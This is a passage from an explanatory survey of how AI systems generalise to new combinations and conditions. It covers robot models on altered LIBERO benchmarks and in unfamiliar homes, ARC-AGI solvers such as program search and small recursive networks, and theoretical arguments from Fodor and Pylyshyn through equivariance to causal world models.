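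Training on whole sequences helped less. A model trained on some sequences completed 40.0% of those, 15.0% of new sequences that partly overlapped with them, and 4.4% of new sequences with no overlap. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast on a real robot, giving partial credit for completed steps. On sequences with no overlap, a model trained on whole sequences averaged about 5% progress, compared with 77% when the researchers split the instruction into a correct list of skills. Splitting the instruction for the model meant it did not have to work out the steps itself, as in the experiments that split SCAN commands in the prompt.

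*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) concludes instead that VLAs usually retain their local skills but send the arm to the wrong target. Correcting the target raised success by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75 on a real robot. The two explanations probably apply to different tasks. A robot that picks up the right bottle but takes it to the wrong place needs a better target, while one that can't grasp an apple from an awkward position needs more training in grasping.

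### Changing the scenes in LIBERO

A VLA can also fail when its task stays the same but the surroundings change. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) altered the benchmark's camera angles, lighting, layouts, instructions and other conditions. Some modest changes to the camera or the robot's starting position reduced success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions had little effect, but further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely, so this result is not good evidence that they understood language.

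Newer models do much better on average. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested one that succeeded in 96.75% of ordinary LIBERO trials and 80.03% of the 10,030 altered tasks, without training on the alterations. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports 97.2% and 79.5% for another model. Training that model on LIBERO-Plus's own data, which contains over 20,000 successful recordings according to *See What Matters* (2026), raised its success rate on the altered tasks only to 82.3%. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports that π0.5 has reached 85.7%.

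These averages include many changes that leave the required movements almost the same. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) also moved the objects and changed the tasks, and found that models that succeeded over 90% of the time on the original benchmark then mostly failed, even when the new tasks used familiar components. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) averages π0.5's scores across the four suites, giving about 96% on each of two kinds of change, but 20.8% when objects swapped positions and 0.75% when the scene stayed the same and the task changed.

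The last figure is far below the 50.9% that Yang and colleagues found for π0.5. They excluded combinations that might be physically difficult, and they used only LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share a scene, so the scene doesn't reveal which one to perform. If each training scene goes with only one task, a model can learn the tasks while relying less on the instruction.

The same paper's reasoning model, also trained only on LIBERO, scored 57.4% on changed tasks and 57.5% on swapped positions. It was less accurate than π0.5 on the other two kinds of change. Its published averages imply a score of about 74% on the original tasks, so its score fell less than π0.5's when the task changed, but from a lower starting point.

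*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applied 22 kinds of fixed change to LIBERO-Goal. X-VLA scored above 90% on ten of them, but it and the other four models in the comparison all scored zero on the same three.

### New homes and the number of training homes

The strongest evidence that VLAs generalise comes from robots working in unfamiliar homes. Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, as well as in mock kitchens and bedrooms. The tasks included putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket. The model first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for it. The researchers ran ten trials per task and gave partial credit, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. They report that the model succeeded consistently across the homes, but sometimes struggled with unfamiliar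 drawer handles and tended to open and close a drawer repeatedly.

To measure the effect of variety, the researchers trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version received the same number of training examples, so the versions differed in the variety of their data but not the amount. Performance in the mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations performed about as well as a model that had also trained on data from those homes.

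Without the other training data, both the 104-location model and one trained on the test homes did much worse, so the 104 locations aren't enough by themselves. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives success rates for versions of the model that lacked one source of data. In the out-of-distribution test, the robot had to put named objects from unfamiliar categories in a drawer.

| Training data | In-distribution test | OOD test |
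|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| No data from fixed robot arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data helped mainly with unfamiliar objects, which suggests that the model could connect the names and appearances of objects it learned from the web with movements it learned from robot data.

In September 2026 the robotics company Figure reported a larger test of Helix 2.5, its model for humanoid robots. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes not used in training. The model, pretrained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a similar model without that pretraining. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, notes that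 a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task, which is much stricter than giving partial credit.

Like Physical Intelligence, Figure ran its own tests, and nobody has independently reviewed the results. Both companies mostly tested familiar kinds of task in new surroundings, so their success doesn't contradict the failures on new combinations of skills. The models that failed had also been fine-tuned on narrow sets of demonstrations, which may have weakened some of what they had learned from broader data.

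### π0.7 and the air fryer

Physical Intelligence made a more direct claim about recombination in April 2026, when *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) described "the first signs of compositional generalization" in the company's newer model. The model's training prompts include the speed and quality of each demonstration and sometimes a picture of the desired next state. The speed and quality labels let the model learn from clumsy or failed attempts without treating them as examples to copy. When the robot is working, a separate image model can generate the pictures, which brings in knowledge from web images and videos.

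In one test, a robot folded shirts although the training data contained no examples of that robot folding laundry. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports an 80% success rate, and Ai and colleagues found that the robot matched expert human operators controlling it for the first time. Robots and tasks can be combined like colours and shapes, and here the robot succeeded at a combination missing from training.

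The other main example is putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* reports that the training data included one robot closing an air fryer and another putting an object in a container, but no complete cooking sequence. The robot opened the air fryer and picked up the potato but couldn't finish the task from a general instruction. It succeeded when the engineers described each step.

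The robot could therefore carry out the new combination before it could plan the steps itself. Ai and colleagues can use such coaching to train a higher-level model that chooses the steps, so that the robot no longer needs a person's help. But the training data then include the sequence of steps, so the later success is weaker evidence that the system can work out a new combination for itself.

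## Architectures with recombination built in

When engineers talked π0.7 through the air-fryer task, they supplied the plan and the network supplied the movements. Some designers build this division of labour into the system. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for such hybrids, describes a Tufts University experiment that paired a pattern-recognising neural network with a conventional planning program. The hybrid solved a three-block Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the better of two VLAs. With four blocks, which it had not seen in training, it succeeded 78% of the time, while both VLAs failed. Marcus adds that the hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy.

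A planner can handle a fourth block in a block puzzle because its rules for moving a block don't depend on how many there are. But it needs a description of the puzzle in terms of objects and legal moves. Critics usually object that built-in structure works only where the designer knew the parts in advance. Modular networks, program search and networks that repeat the same layers differ considerably in how much the designer has to know.

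### Networks assembled from modules

In 2016 Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks, which answer questions about pictures by assembling a different network for each question. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the procedure is roughly this:

1. A language parser turns the question into a plan and selects a small network, or module, for each step.
2. One module marks the circles in the picture, and the next shifts the marked area upwards.
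3. Another module marks everything red.
4. A fourth keeps only the places that appear in both sets of marks.
5. The last module answers yes if anything remains.

The training data consist of pictures, questions and correct answers, with no labels for what each module should mark. But the module for circles is used in many questions, and it can help answer all of them only if it finds circles. A question about green shapes above squares then needs only new connections between existing modules.

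The researchers selected the kinds of module, and the parser determined their layout. *Systematic Generalization* (2019), by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, used questions about pairs of objects to test how much depends on such choices. Modular networks handled new pairs much better than ordinary networks did, but only with a suitable layout. Methods that learned the layout during training often produced an unsuitable one.

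Modules don't reliably specialise on their own. A module that does slightly better early in training can receive more of the work, learn more from it and end up doing nearly everything, a problem called module collapse. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) cite several studies of such failures and accept that a modular architecture isn't enough by itself.

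Their own contribution is a theory of how much data modularity can save. They consider tasks of the form

y(x) = g₁(U₁x) + g₂(U₂x) + … + g_k(U_kx),

where each U picks out a few directions in the input x, and each g is an unknown function of those directions. (They also divide the sum by √k.) In their model, the number of examples that an ordinary network needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For a modular network with the right structure, it doesn't depend on the number of dimensions at all. The earlier example of ten attributes with ten values each, which make ten billion combinations, shows why. If the answer is a sum of five parts that each depend on two attributes, five tables of 100 entries describe it completely.

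The theory treats networks as linear functions of their parameters, which real ones are not. It also adds up the modules' outputs, which is the same favourable case as the colour-and-shape grid, where 19 cells determined 100. The saving requires modules that match the parts of the task, so Boopathy and colleagues propose a learning rule that aligns the two. They report better generalisation, in and out of distribution, on sums of sine waves and on an artificial image task. With this rule, the designer doesn't need to know what each part does, but still has to know that the task splits into parts of roughly this form. The ordinary networks in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments learned to recombine modules without even this help, though they needed a great many different tasks.

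### A program that adds to its own library

Program search makes recombination explicit. A solution is a program, and any function that produces a grid can pass it to any function that accepts one. The difficulty is the number of candidates, since ten functions already make a million chains of six. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, keeps its programs short by inventing new functions. It repeats three stages:

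1. It searches for programs that solve the given tasks, while a neural network suggests which functions to try first.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in the solutions, and stores one as a new function if this makes the library and the solutions shorter in total.
3. It trains the network on the solved tasks and on invented tasks, which it makes by running random programs.

Suppose the search has solved two grid puzzles with these programs:

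keep largest object → crop → mirror → recolour

fill holes → keep largest object → crop → mirror

Both programs contain the same three calls. Storing them once as a function F adds three calls but shortens each program by two, so the total falls from eight calls to seven. The greater benefit is in later searches. If a puzzle needs F and three other calls, there are 11⁴, or 14,641, four-call chains to consider with F in the library, compared with a million six-call chains without it. Other searches become slightly slower, because a three-call program without F is now one of 1,331 candidates instead of 1,000.

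In Ellis and colleagues' experiments with lists of numbers, DreamCoder built a function for finding the largest element, used it to find the nth largest, and used that to sort. So the designer doesn't have to supply every function. But DreamCoder can't learn an operation that no combination of its starting functions can express, and in practice it can't find one that takes dozens of calls until its library contains the intermediate steps.

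### AlexNot

AlexNot, the system that Case and Danger combined with the winning network of 2025, uses no neural network of its own. It runs an evolutionary search over programs, with hand-written pattern-matchers to suggest promising ones, and selects for programs that compress the examples well. In an invented example, a 40-bit program gets three cells of a 10 × 10 grid wrong. Correcting each cell takes about 10 bits, 7 for its position and 3 for its colour, which brings the total to 70. A 60-bit program that gets every cell right is therefore the better explanation. AlexNot keeps a range of good programs instead of only the best one, and people can read all of them.

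AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the top entries in the 2025 competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% at $0.20 per puzzle, and that the third-place entry scored 12.64%. NVARC therefore cost more than 5,000 times as much per puzzle as AlexNot. But the competition entries were tested on private puzzles, and AlexNot's hand-written hints may suit the public ones better.

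Together, the two systems scored 31.5% on the competition leaderboard, 7.5 points above NVARC's 2025 score. The exact gain is uncertain because leaderboard scores during a competition come from a different set of hidden puzzles than the final scores. An improvement is still plausible because solvers may submit two answers per puzzle, so combining two systems that fail on different puzzles can raise the score.

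The objection about known parts applies strongly to AlexNot, because its designers wrote pattern-matchers for the core knowledge that Chollet's puzzles assume. Case and Danger also used the approach to recover differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. This suggests that the search method carries over to other fields, though equations need their own building blocks. Case and Danger consider combining symbolic methods with neural networks more promising than returning to purely symbolic AI.

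### Letting a language model write the programs

A language model that has learned Python can propose programs without a hand-made set of functions. *ARC Prize 2025* describes several systems that generate many candidates, test them on a puzzle's examples and revise the best. Eric Pang's version builds a library as it goes, much as DreamCoder does. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that it scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1, at about $2.56 per puzzle, and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Jeremy Berman's version evolves instructions in English, and with the language model Grok-4 it scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports 66.7% and 16.0% for Grok-4 alone, so the search added about 13 points on each benchmark.

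These systems address the objection by taking their parts from pretraining, so they are evidence for scale as much as for structure. They also depend on a capable model. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, reports that two researchers spent about three months on program-writing for ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the benchmark, says scores below 5% are generally not meaningful.

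### Two small networks that refine their answers

Looped, or recurrent-depth, networks apply the same layers repeatedly instead of giving each part a separate place, as modular networks and program search do. This lets a small network carry out a long computation. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, describes such a network, HRM, with 27 million parameters and two modules. One module updates its state slowly, for something like planning, and the other updates quickly to work out details. An outer loop feeds the result back in up to 16 times, and the network learns when to stop.

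HRM's paper reported 41% on ARC-AGI-1 and attributed the score to a brain-inspired design. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed much of the score but not the explanation. On hidden puzzles, HRM solved 32% of ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per puzzle, and 2% of ARC-AGI-2. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary, untuned transformer of the same size, accuracy came within about 5 points of HRM's. The outer refinement loop mattered far more. One refinement raised accuracy by 13 points, and eight passes gave twice the accuracy of one.

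Most of this benefit came from training. A network trained with 16 passes but limited to one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. The loop apparently helps more by improving the network's first answer during training than by correcting a poor answer at test time.

Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with a single two-layer network and 7 million parameters. It keeps the question x, a current answer y and a working state z, and proceeds as follows:

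1. It updates z from x, y and z, six times in a row.
2. It updates y from y and z, once.
3. It repeats both steps three times, which completes one pass.
4. It starts the next pass from the y and z it has reached, for up to 16 passes.

The network has only two layers, but it reuses them, so each pass applies 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 layers and 16 passes apply 672. TRM scored 44.6% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one feature at a time, trained on 1,000 examples, and measured accuracy on very hard Sudokus.

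| Version | Accuracy on hard Sudokus |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks instead of one | 82.4% |
| Four layers with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| One state instead of separate y and z | 71.9% |
| Training signal from only the last two updates, as in HRM | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

Cutting the training signal short caused by far the largest drop in accuracy, which suggests that HRM was limited mainly by how it learned rather than by how its modules were arranged. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) supports this, since it raised HRM's own Sudoku accuracy from 54.5% to 96.9% and concludes that the split into two modules wasn't the core of HRM's success. A bigger network lowered accuracy, probably because 1,000 examples are too few to train it well.

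TRM's 87.4% accuracy on Sudoku came from a version without self-attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate any position to any other. This version uses fixed connections between cells, which suit a 9 × 9 grid. The version with self-attention reached only 74.7% on Sudoku, but it reached 85.3% on large mazes, where the version with fixed connections scored 0%. TRM's designer didn't have to specify the parts of a puzzle, but still had to choose a network that suited its shape.

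### What the puzzle label does

To solve a puzzle, HRM and TRM receive the new grid and a label for the puzzle, but not its examples. They must learn what each label stands for during training, so a new puzzle requires more training. The training data therefore includes the examples from the evaluation puzzles, though not the answers to their tests.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, replaced each label in a released version of TRM with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Without the label, the network has no information about the rule, so the drop doesn't mean that it had memorised answers. They suggest that each label might act like a stored program that the shared network runs, but they haven't looked inside the network to test this.

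They also found that repetition improves TRM's accuracy only slightly on these puzzles. It solved 38.25% of them after the first step and 40.5% after the fourth, and two extra steps made no difference. Voting helped more. TRM normally answers 1,000 rotated, mirrored, shifted and recoloured versions of each puzzle and submits the most common answer. When it answered only the original version, its accuracy was 29.25%.

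It is unclear how much these networks reuse what they learn on one puzzle to solve another. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the examples from the evaluation puzzles alone, leaving out 560 other puzzles, accuracy fell only from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concludes that HRM mostly learns each rule separately, as in test-time training. But the remaining 400 puzzles could still help one another. CompressARC, a 76,000-parameter network that trains on one puzzle at a time, solves about 20%, and ARC Prize guesses that HRM would do about the same under that restriction. If so, about half of HRM's score depends on training on other puzzles, and some of that half could come from components that puzzles share.

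The altered versions of each puzzle also reflect the designers' knowledge that rotating or recolouring a grid normally preserves the rule. This knowledge matters a great deal in training. ARC Prize found that results were much worse without altered versions, but that 300 per puzzle did nearly as well as 1,000, and even 30 came within 4% of the best result.

### Loops and longer problems

Repeating a layer has a clearer advantage when a problem grows longer but each step stays the same. To decide whether 1011 contains an odd number of 1s, one can start at "even", read the digits in order, and switch between "even" and "odd" at each 1, ending on "odd". A network with 12 different layers has to fit this procedure into 12 stages, however long the input is. A looped network can learn one step and run it 20 times for 20 digits or 50 times for 50.

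In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), Ying Fan and colleagues tested transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly on tasks such as parity, copying and addition. In training, they matched the number of loops to the number of steps the task required, without showing the network the intermediate results. The looped networks generalised to longer inputs much better than transformers of fixed depth. The researchers didn't need to specify what happens in each step, but they needed to know that repeating one step solves the problem and roughly how many steps each input length takes.

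Loops don't help in the same way with new combinations of different operations. The best network in COGITAO's main test applied one layer repeatedly, yet it still failed on the missing pair of transformations. Looping suits parity, which repeats the same operation, but "rotate, then crop" requires switching operations at the right moment.

### A small transformer without loops

Ordinary transformers have since matched the looped ones on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports training a small one from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model also learns a label for each puzzle. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, so its results on both benchmarks are about the same as TRM's.

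Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter transformer that does far better. Its input includes an example from the puzzle, the new grid, and the row and column of every cell. Training it to predict four cells ahead instead of one was enough by itself to raise accuracy from about 70% to 76%. Simple hand-written checks reject answers that break a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between input and output size. The company reported the result itself, on public puzzles. If the result holds up, a small network can do well without a hierarchy or a loop, but knowledge of the puzzle format helps a great deal.

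### Small specialists and large general models

The table compares these systems with recent general models. The small networks' scores are for public puzzles, which may be easier than the hidden ones. HRM scored 41% on the public puzzles but only 32% on the hidden ones.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Reported computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | none | – | 13.3% | $0.000035 per puzzle |
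| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% | 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | about three days on four H100 processors |
| Vakde's transformer | – | 44% | 7% | $0.67 for the run |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | 76% | 17% | about four hours on one H100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | over 90% | over 90% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 97–98% | – | $0.50–0.60 per puzzle |

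The figures in the last two rows come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT*. In 2025, TRM's reported score on ARC-AGI-1 was still higher than those of several large models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 37.0%, though not Grok-4. General models have since moved far ahead, as one would expect from Sutton's essay, and the gap is widest on ARC-AGI-2, where puzzles combine several rules.

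The specialists are still far cheaper. Vakde's entire run, including training, cost about as much as running Claude Opus 5 on a single puzzle, and the Opus figure excludes what Anthropic spent on training. The specialists also need far less data. HRM trained on 960 puzzles and altered versions of them, while a general model learns from much of the web and possibly from millions of artificial ARC puzzles. But a general model can also write software or prove theorems, which a TRM trained on grids cannot do.

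Sapient Intelligence has tried to apply HRM's design to language. The company claims that it trained HRM-Text, a model with a billion parameters, on 40 billion tokens in a day for about $1,000, whereas comparable models use trillions of tokens (Sapient Intelligence, 2026). It reports scores of 60.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 56.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems. According to The Indian Express' *What is HRM-Text, a new frontier-level AI model built from scratch*, the loops made training on language unstable, so the company had to add a method for controlling the internal signals and begin with shallow loops.

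HRM-Text was trained only on instructions paired with answers, not on raw text. These pairs resemble exam questions much more than web pages do, so the model's efficiency may come from the data as well as the loops. Training an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same pairs would separate the two effects. On ARC-AGI-1, a comparison of this kind reduced the apparent advantage of HRM's hierarchy to about 5 points.

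## What would count as robustness by construction

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argue that a theory of the mind must explain why people are systematic, not just allow them to be, so systematicity has to follow from the mind's architecture. Similarly, when an AI system copes with new combinations, one can ask whether something in its design ensures this or whether it has merely passed the tests so far.

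Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Mental abilities come in related groups. No English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John".
2. Someone who had memorised a phrase book could easily have such gaps, because one can learn any entry without the rest.
3. If the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules, anyone who can think one can think the other.
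4. In a neural network, as Fodor and Pylyshyn describe it, each thought is a unit with causal links to other units. The units have no parts in common, so a network could contain any collection of them, however patchy.
5. A designer could decide to build only networks with both thoughts or neither. But this merely stipulates the result, and the theory still needs a mechanism that enforces it.

They conclude that the mind is not a network at the level of thoughts, though a network might implement a symbol system, as a computer's circuits do.

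One of their examples of an impossible mind can draw a simple inference from premises with one, three or five parts but not two, four or six. The meta-learning network MLC had a similar gap when its training left out repetitions of length four.

The explanation in step 3 also depends on the language, because "John" and "loves" have to mean the same thing in both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that idioms break this rule. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help anyone understand "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died.

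### Replies from Smolensky and from training

The description of networks in step 4 is open to challenge, because a network can represent a thought as a pattern over many units. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes how to give such patterns parts. Each role in a sentence has a vector, and so does each word that can fill it. To put a word in a role, the network multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a table of products. It then adds the tables for all the words together to represent the whole sentence.

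For example, let John be (2, 1), the girl (1, 3), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). Then

Adding the vector for John as lover, (2, 2, 1, 1), to the vector for the girl as loved one, (1, −1, 3, −3), gives the vector for "John loves the girl", (3, 1, 4, −2).

Averaging the first two numbers and then the last two gives the lover's vector, (2, 1), which is John's. "The girl loves John" is encoded as (3, −1, 4, 2), and the same procedure gives (1, 3), the vector for the girl. The network can recover John even though no single number in the sum stands for him, and a new name can fill either role as soon as it has a vector.

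According to *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that Smolensky's system still didn't make systematicity necessary. Russin and colleagues describe two answers to this kind of objection. Robert Hadley pointed out that the demand is too strong, since a programmer can also build a symbol system with gaps in its systematicity. David Chalmers argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument proves too much, because they accept that a network can implement a symbol system, but their reasons for denying that networks are systematic would apply to that network too.

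Hadley's point matters for engineering because it means that symbols guarantee nothing unless the rules that use them are general. Whether a network "merely" implements a symbol system matters much less. An engineer would be glad to have such a network, even if it would disappoint a psychologist looking for a new theory of the mind.

The other reply, which Russin and colleagues favour, is that training can supply what the architecture doesn't, which would make training the enforcing mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. Woydt and colleagues agree that a training method would refute Fodor and Pylyshyn if it reliably produced compositional networks. A single such network wouldn't, because Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that one could exist. Given MLC's erratic mistakes, Woydt and colleagues don't think anyone has found such a method.

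Even when a training method is reliable, a particular network may not have learned the rule, but sometimes one can check. In the parity task for looped networks, the repeated step has only four cases to handle, since the state is even or odd and the next digit is 0 or 1. If the step gets all four right and always passes on exactly "even" or "odd", the answer is right for strings of any length. This holds whether a person wrote the step or a network learned it. If the state is instead a number that can drift a little at each step, passing the four tests does not guarantee that the step will still work at the millionth digit.

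### Symmetry in the architecture

Convolution is the best-known structure that guarantees something about new inputs. A convolutional layer slides the same small set of weights w along its input x. In one dimension, its output at position i is

y(i) = Σ w(j) · x(i + j), summed over the positions j in the filter.

Now move the input s places to the right, so that x′(i) = x(i − s). The new output is

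y′(i) = Σ w(j) · x(i + j − s) = y(i − s),

which is the old output moved s places to the right. For instance, a filter that subtracts each number from the next turns 0 0 5 5 0 0 into 0 5 0 −5 0. If the 5s move one place, the output becomes 0 0 5 0 −5. Mathematicians call this property equivariance. If a later layer keeps only the largest value, the result is 5 in both cases, which makes the network invariant to the shift.

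The proof holds for any weights, so training cannot break the property. This is the kind of explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, though for a much simpler ability. Real networks have the property only approximately, partly because objects can move past the edge of the picture. Many networks also keep only every second output to save computation, so a shift of one pixel can change their answer.

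A false symmetry does permanent damage. Suppose a digit reader f has to satisfy

f(half-turn of x) = f(x)

for every image x. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the reader must give both the same label. If all ten digits are equally common and turned 6s look just like 9s, its accuracy can't exceed 90%, however much data it trains on. The designer has ruled out one of the two worlds in the impossibility argument, and it was the real one.

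Before building in a symmetry, one can check whether it preserves labels by transforming labelled examples and asking people whether the labels still apply. Many distribution shifts have no symmetry to build in. For example, nobody can write down a transformation that turns any photograph into a sketch, or one hospital's slides into another's.

A large trained model can acquire a simple symmetry without retraining. If f gives a score for each label, then

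g(x) = ½ f(x) + ½ f(half-turn of x)

is exactly invariant to half-turns, whatever f is, at twice the cost. The same trick works for any finite set of transformations that includes all their combinations and inverses. The small recursive network TRM does something similar when it votes over rotated and recoloured versions of a puzzle. But invariance only means that g is equally accurate on upright and turned images. If f gives confident nonsense for turned images, averaging can make g worse than f on upright ones.

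### A theorem about new combinations

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a guarantee for new combinations of parts. In their main example, a program draws two simple shapes, called sprites, on a black canvas. It receives the position, shape, size and colour of each, and a network has to learn to draw the same pictures from the same descriptions. They write such a process as

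f(z₁, …, z_K) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Here z₁ describes the first part, φ₁ turns this description into a picture of the part, and C combines the pictures, in this case by laying one sprite over the other. If the network fits the training distribution perfectly, it will also draw every new combination correctly under these conditions:

- The network has the same form as the true process, with the same C and a separate smooth function for each part.
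- Every description of a part that occurs in the test also occurs in training, though perhaps with other partners.
- The training pictures reveal each part completely. If one sprite can cover another, every pixel of the covered sprite must be visible in at least one picture.
- For at least one training example, the network's pictures of the separate parts match the true ones. (The experiments worked without any special effort to ensure this.)

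The proof is easiest to follow if C adds the pictures together. When only the first sprite's description changes, any change in the picture is due to that sprite. The training data therefore determine how each sprite's picture responds to every change in its description. Adding up these changes from the known starting point gives the whole function. This argument is a continuous version of completing the ten-by-ten grid of colours and shapes from 19 cells.

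The second condition is strict because the "parts" are whole sprites. A network that has drawn red circles and blue squares separately can draw them together, but the theorem doesn't cover a network drawing a red circle for the first time. To cover that case, the designer would have to treat colour and shape as separate parts and know how they combine.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem with 100,000 training pictures per network. The table shows R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always drawing the average picture.

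| Network and training pictures | Familiar combinations | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one sprite varies at a time | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Network with separate parts, one sprite varies at a time | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Separate parts, sprites always fairly similar | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| Separate parts, sprites so similar that some pixels stay hidden | – | 0.589 |
| Separate parts, a range of positions missing | 0.954 | 0.895 |

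The ordinary network could fit the training pictures, but nothing required it to treat the sprites separately. When a range of positions was missing from training, the average score fell only a little, but the errors were concentrated at those positions, so a good average could hide a predictable failure. Another version, which allowed transparent pixels, scored 0.979 on all combinations even though no training set can satisfy the third condition for it. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

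Object-centred models, which try to represent a picture as a set of separate objects, are the natural application. Slot Attention, for example, draws each object separately and then overlays the results, so its drawing stage has the form f. But the overlay uses transparency, which the theorem doesn't strictly cover. Slot Attention also has to work out the objects from the picture, whereas Wiedemer and colleagues supplied correct descriptions of them. In a 2024 follow-up, Wiedemer and others proved a version for networks that translate pictures into objects and back, provided that the drawing stage has a suitable structure and the two translations stay consistent with each other on new combinations of objects.

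Anyone who controls the program that makes the pictures can check all these conditions. With photographs, one could test whether moving an object changes only the pixels it covers or uncovers, but shadows and reflections would often make the test fail. For language, as Wiedemer and colleagues point out, nobody knows C in advance. Their proof also requires a perfect fit and gives no limit on how much a small training error can grow. A large language model has neither a known C nor a perfect fit, so the theorem gives no assurance about it, even if it recombines words well.

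### What a robust agent must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind conclude that a robust agent must have learned a causal model, which describes how variables affect one another and so predicts what happens when something changes one of them. In the numerical example that introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM), X₁ was a cause of Y and X₂ was an effect, so tampering with X₁ changes Y but tampering with X₂ doesn't. A table of correlations can't show this difference.

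Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of such changes, one can recover an approximate causal model from those decisions. The model becomes more accurate as the decisions get closer to optimal.

An invented medical case illustrates the method. In the clinic as it is now, treatment B is better than treatment A by 2 units of benefit. If a certain change occurs, A becomes better by an unknown amount d. Suppose the change occurs with probability q. An optimal agent switches from B to A when

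q · d = (1 − q) · 2.

If it switches at q = ¼, d is 6. With enough such comparisons, an observer can work out the probabilities behind the benefits, and from those the causal relations.

This theorem doesn't show how to build a robust agent, because its proof assumes that one already exists. Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these changes, but the builder still has to obtain the model. Observation alone usually isn't enough. If two variables rise and fall together, either could be the cause, and the two possibilities differ only when somebody intervenes, so telling them apart requires experiments or prior assumptions. IRM used differences between environments instead, but it had little success on realistic data. The theorem also lets the agent adopt a different policy for each change, so the agent needs some way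 to find out what has changed.

A causal model covers changes in how its variables get their values, but not the effects of a variable it leaves out, such as a new drug that interacts with both treatments. Researchers can check a proposed model by making some of the changes and comparing the results with its predictions. A large trained model could in principle have learned a causal model, especially if it can experiment. But to establish this with the theorem, researchers would first have to know that its decisions were nearly optimal under a very wide range of changes, which would mean they already knew it was robust.

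### Checking, abstaining and asking

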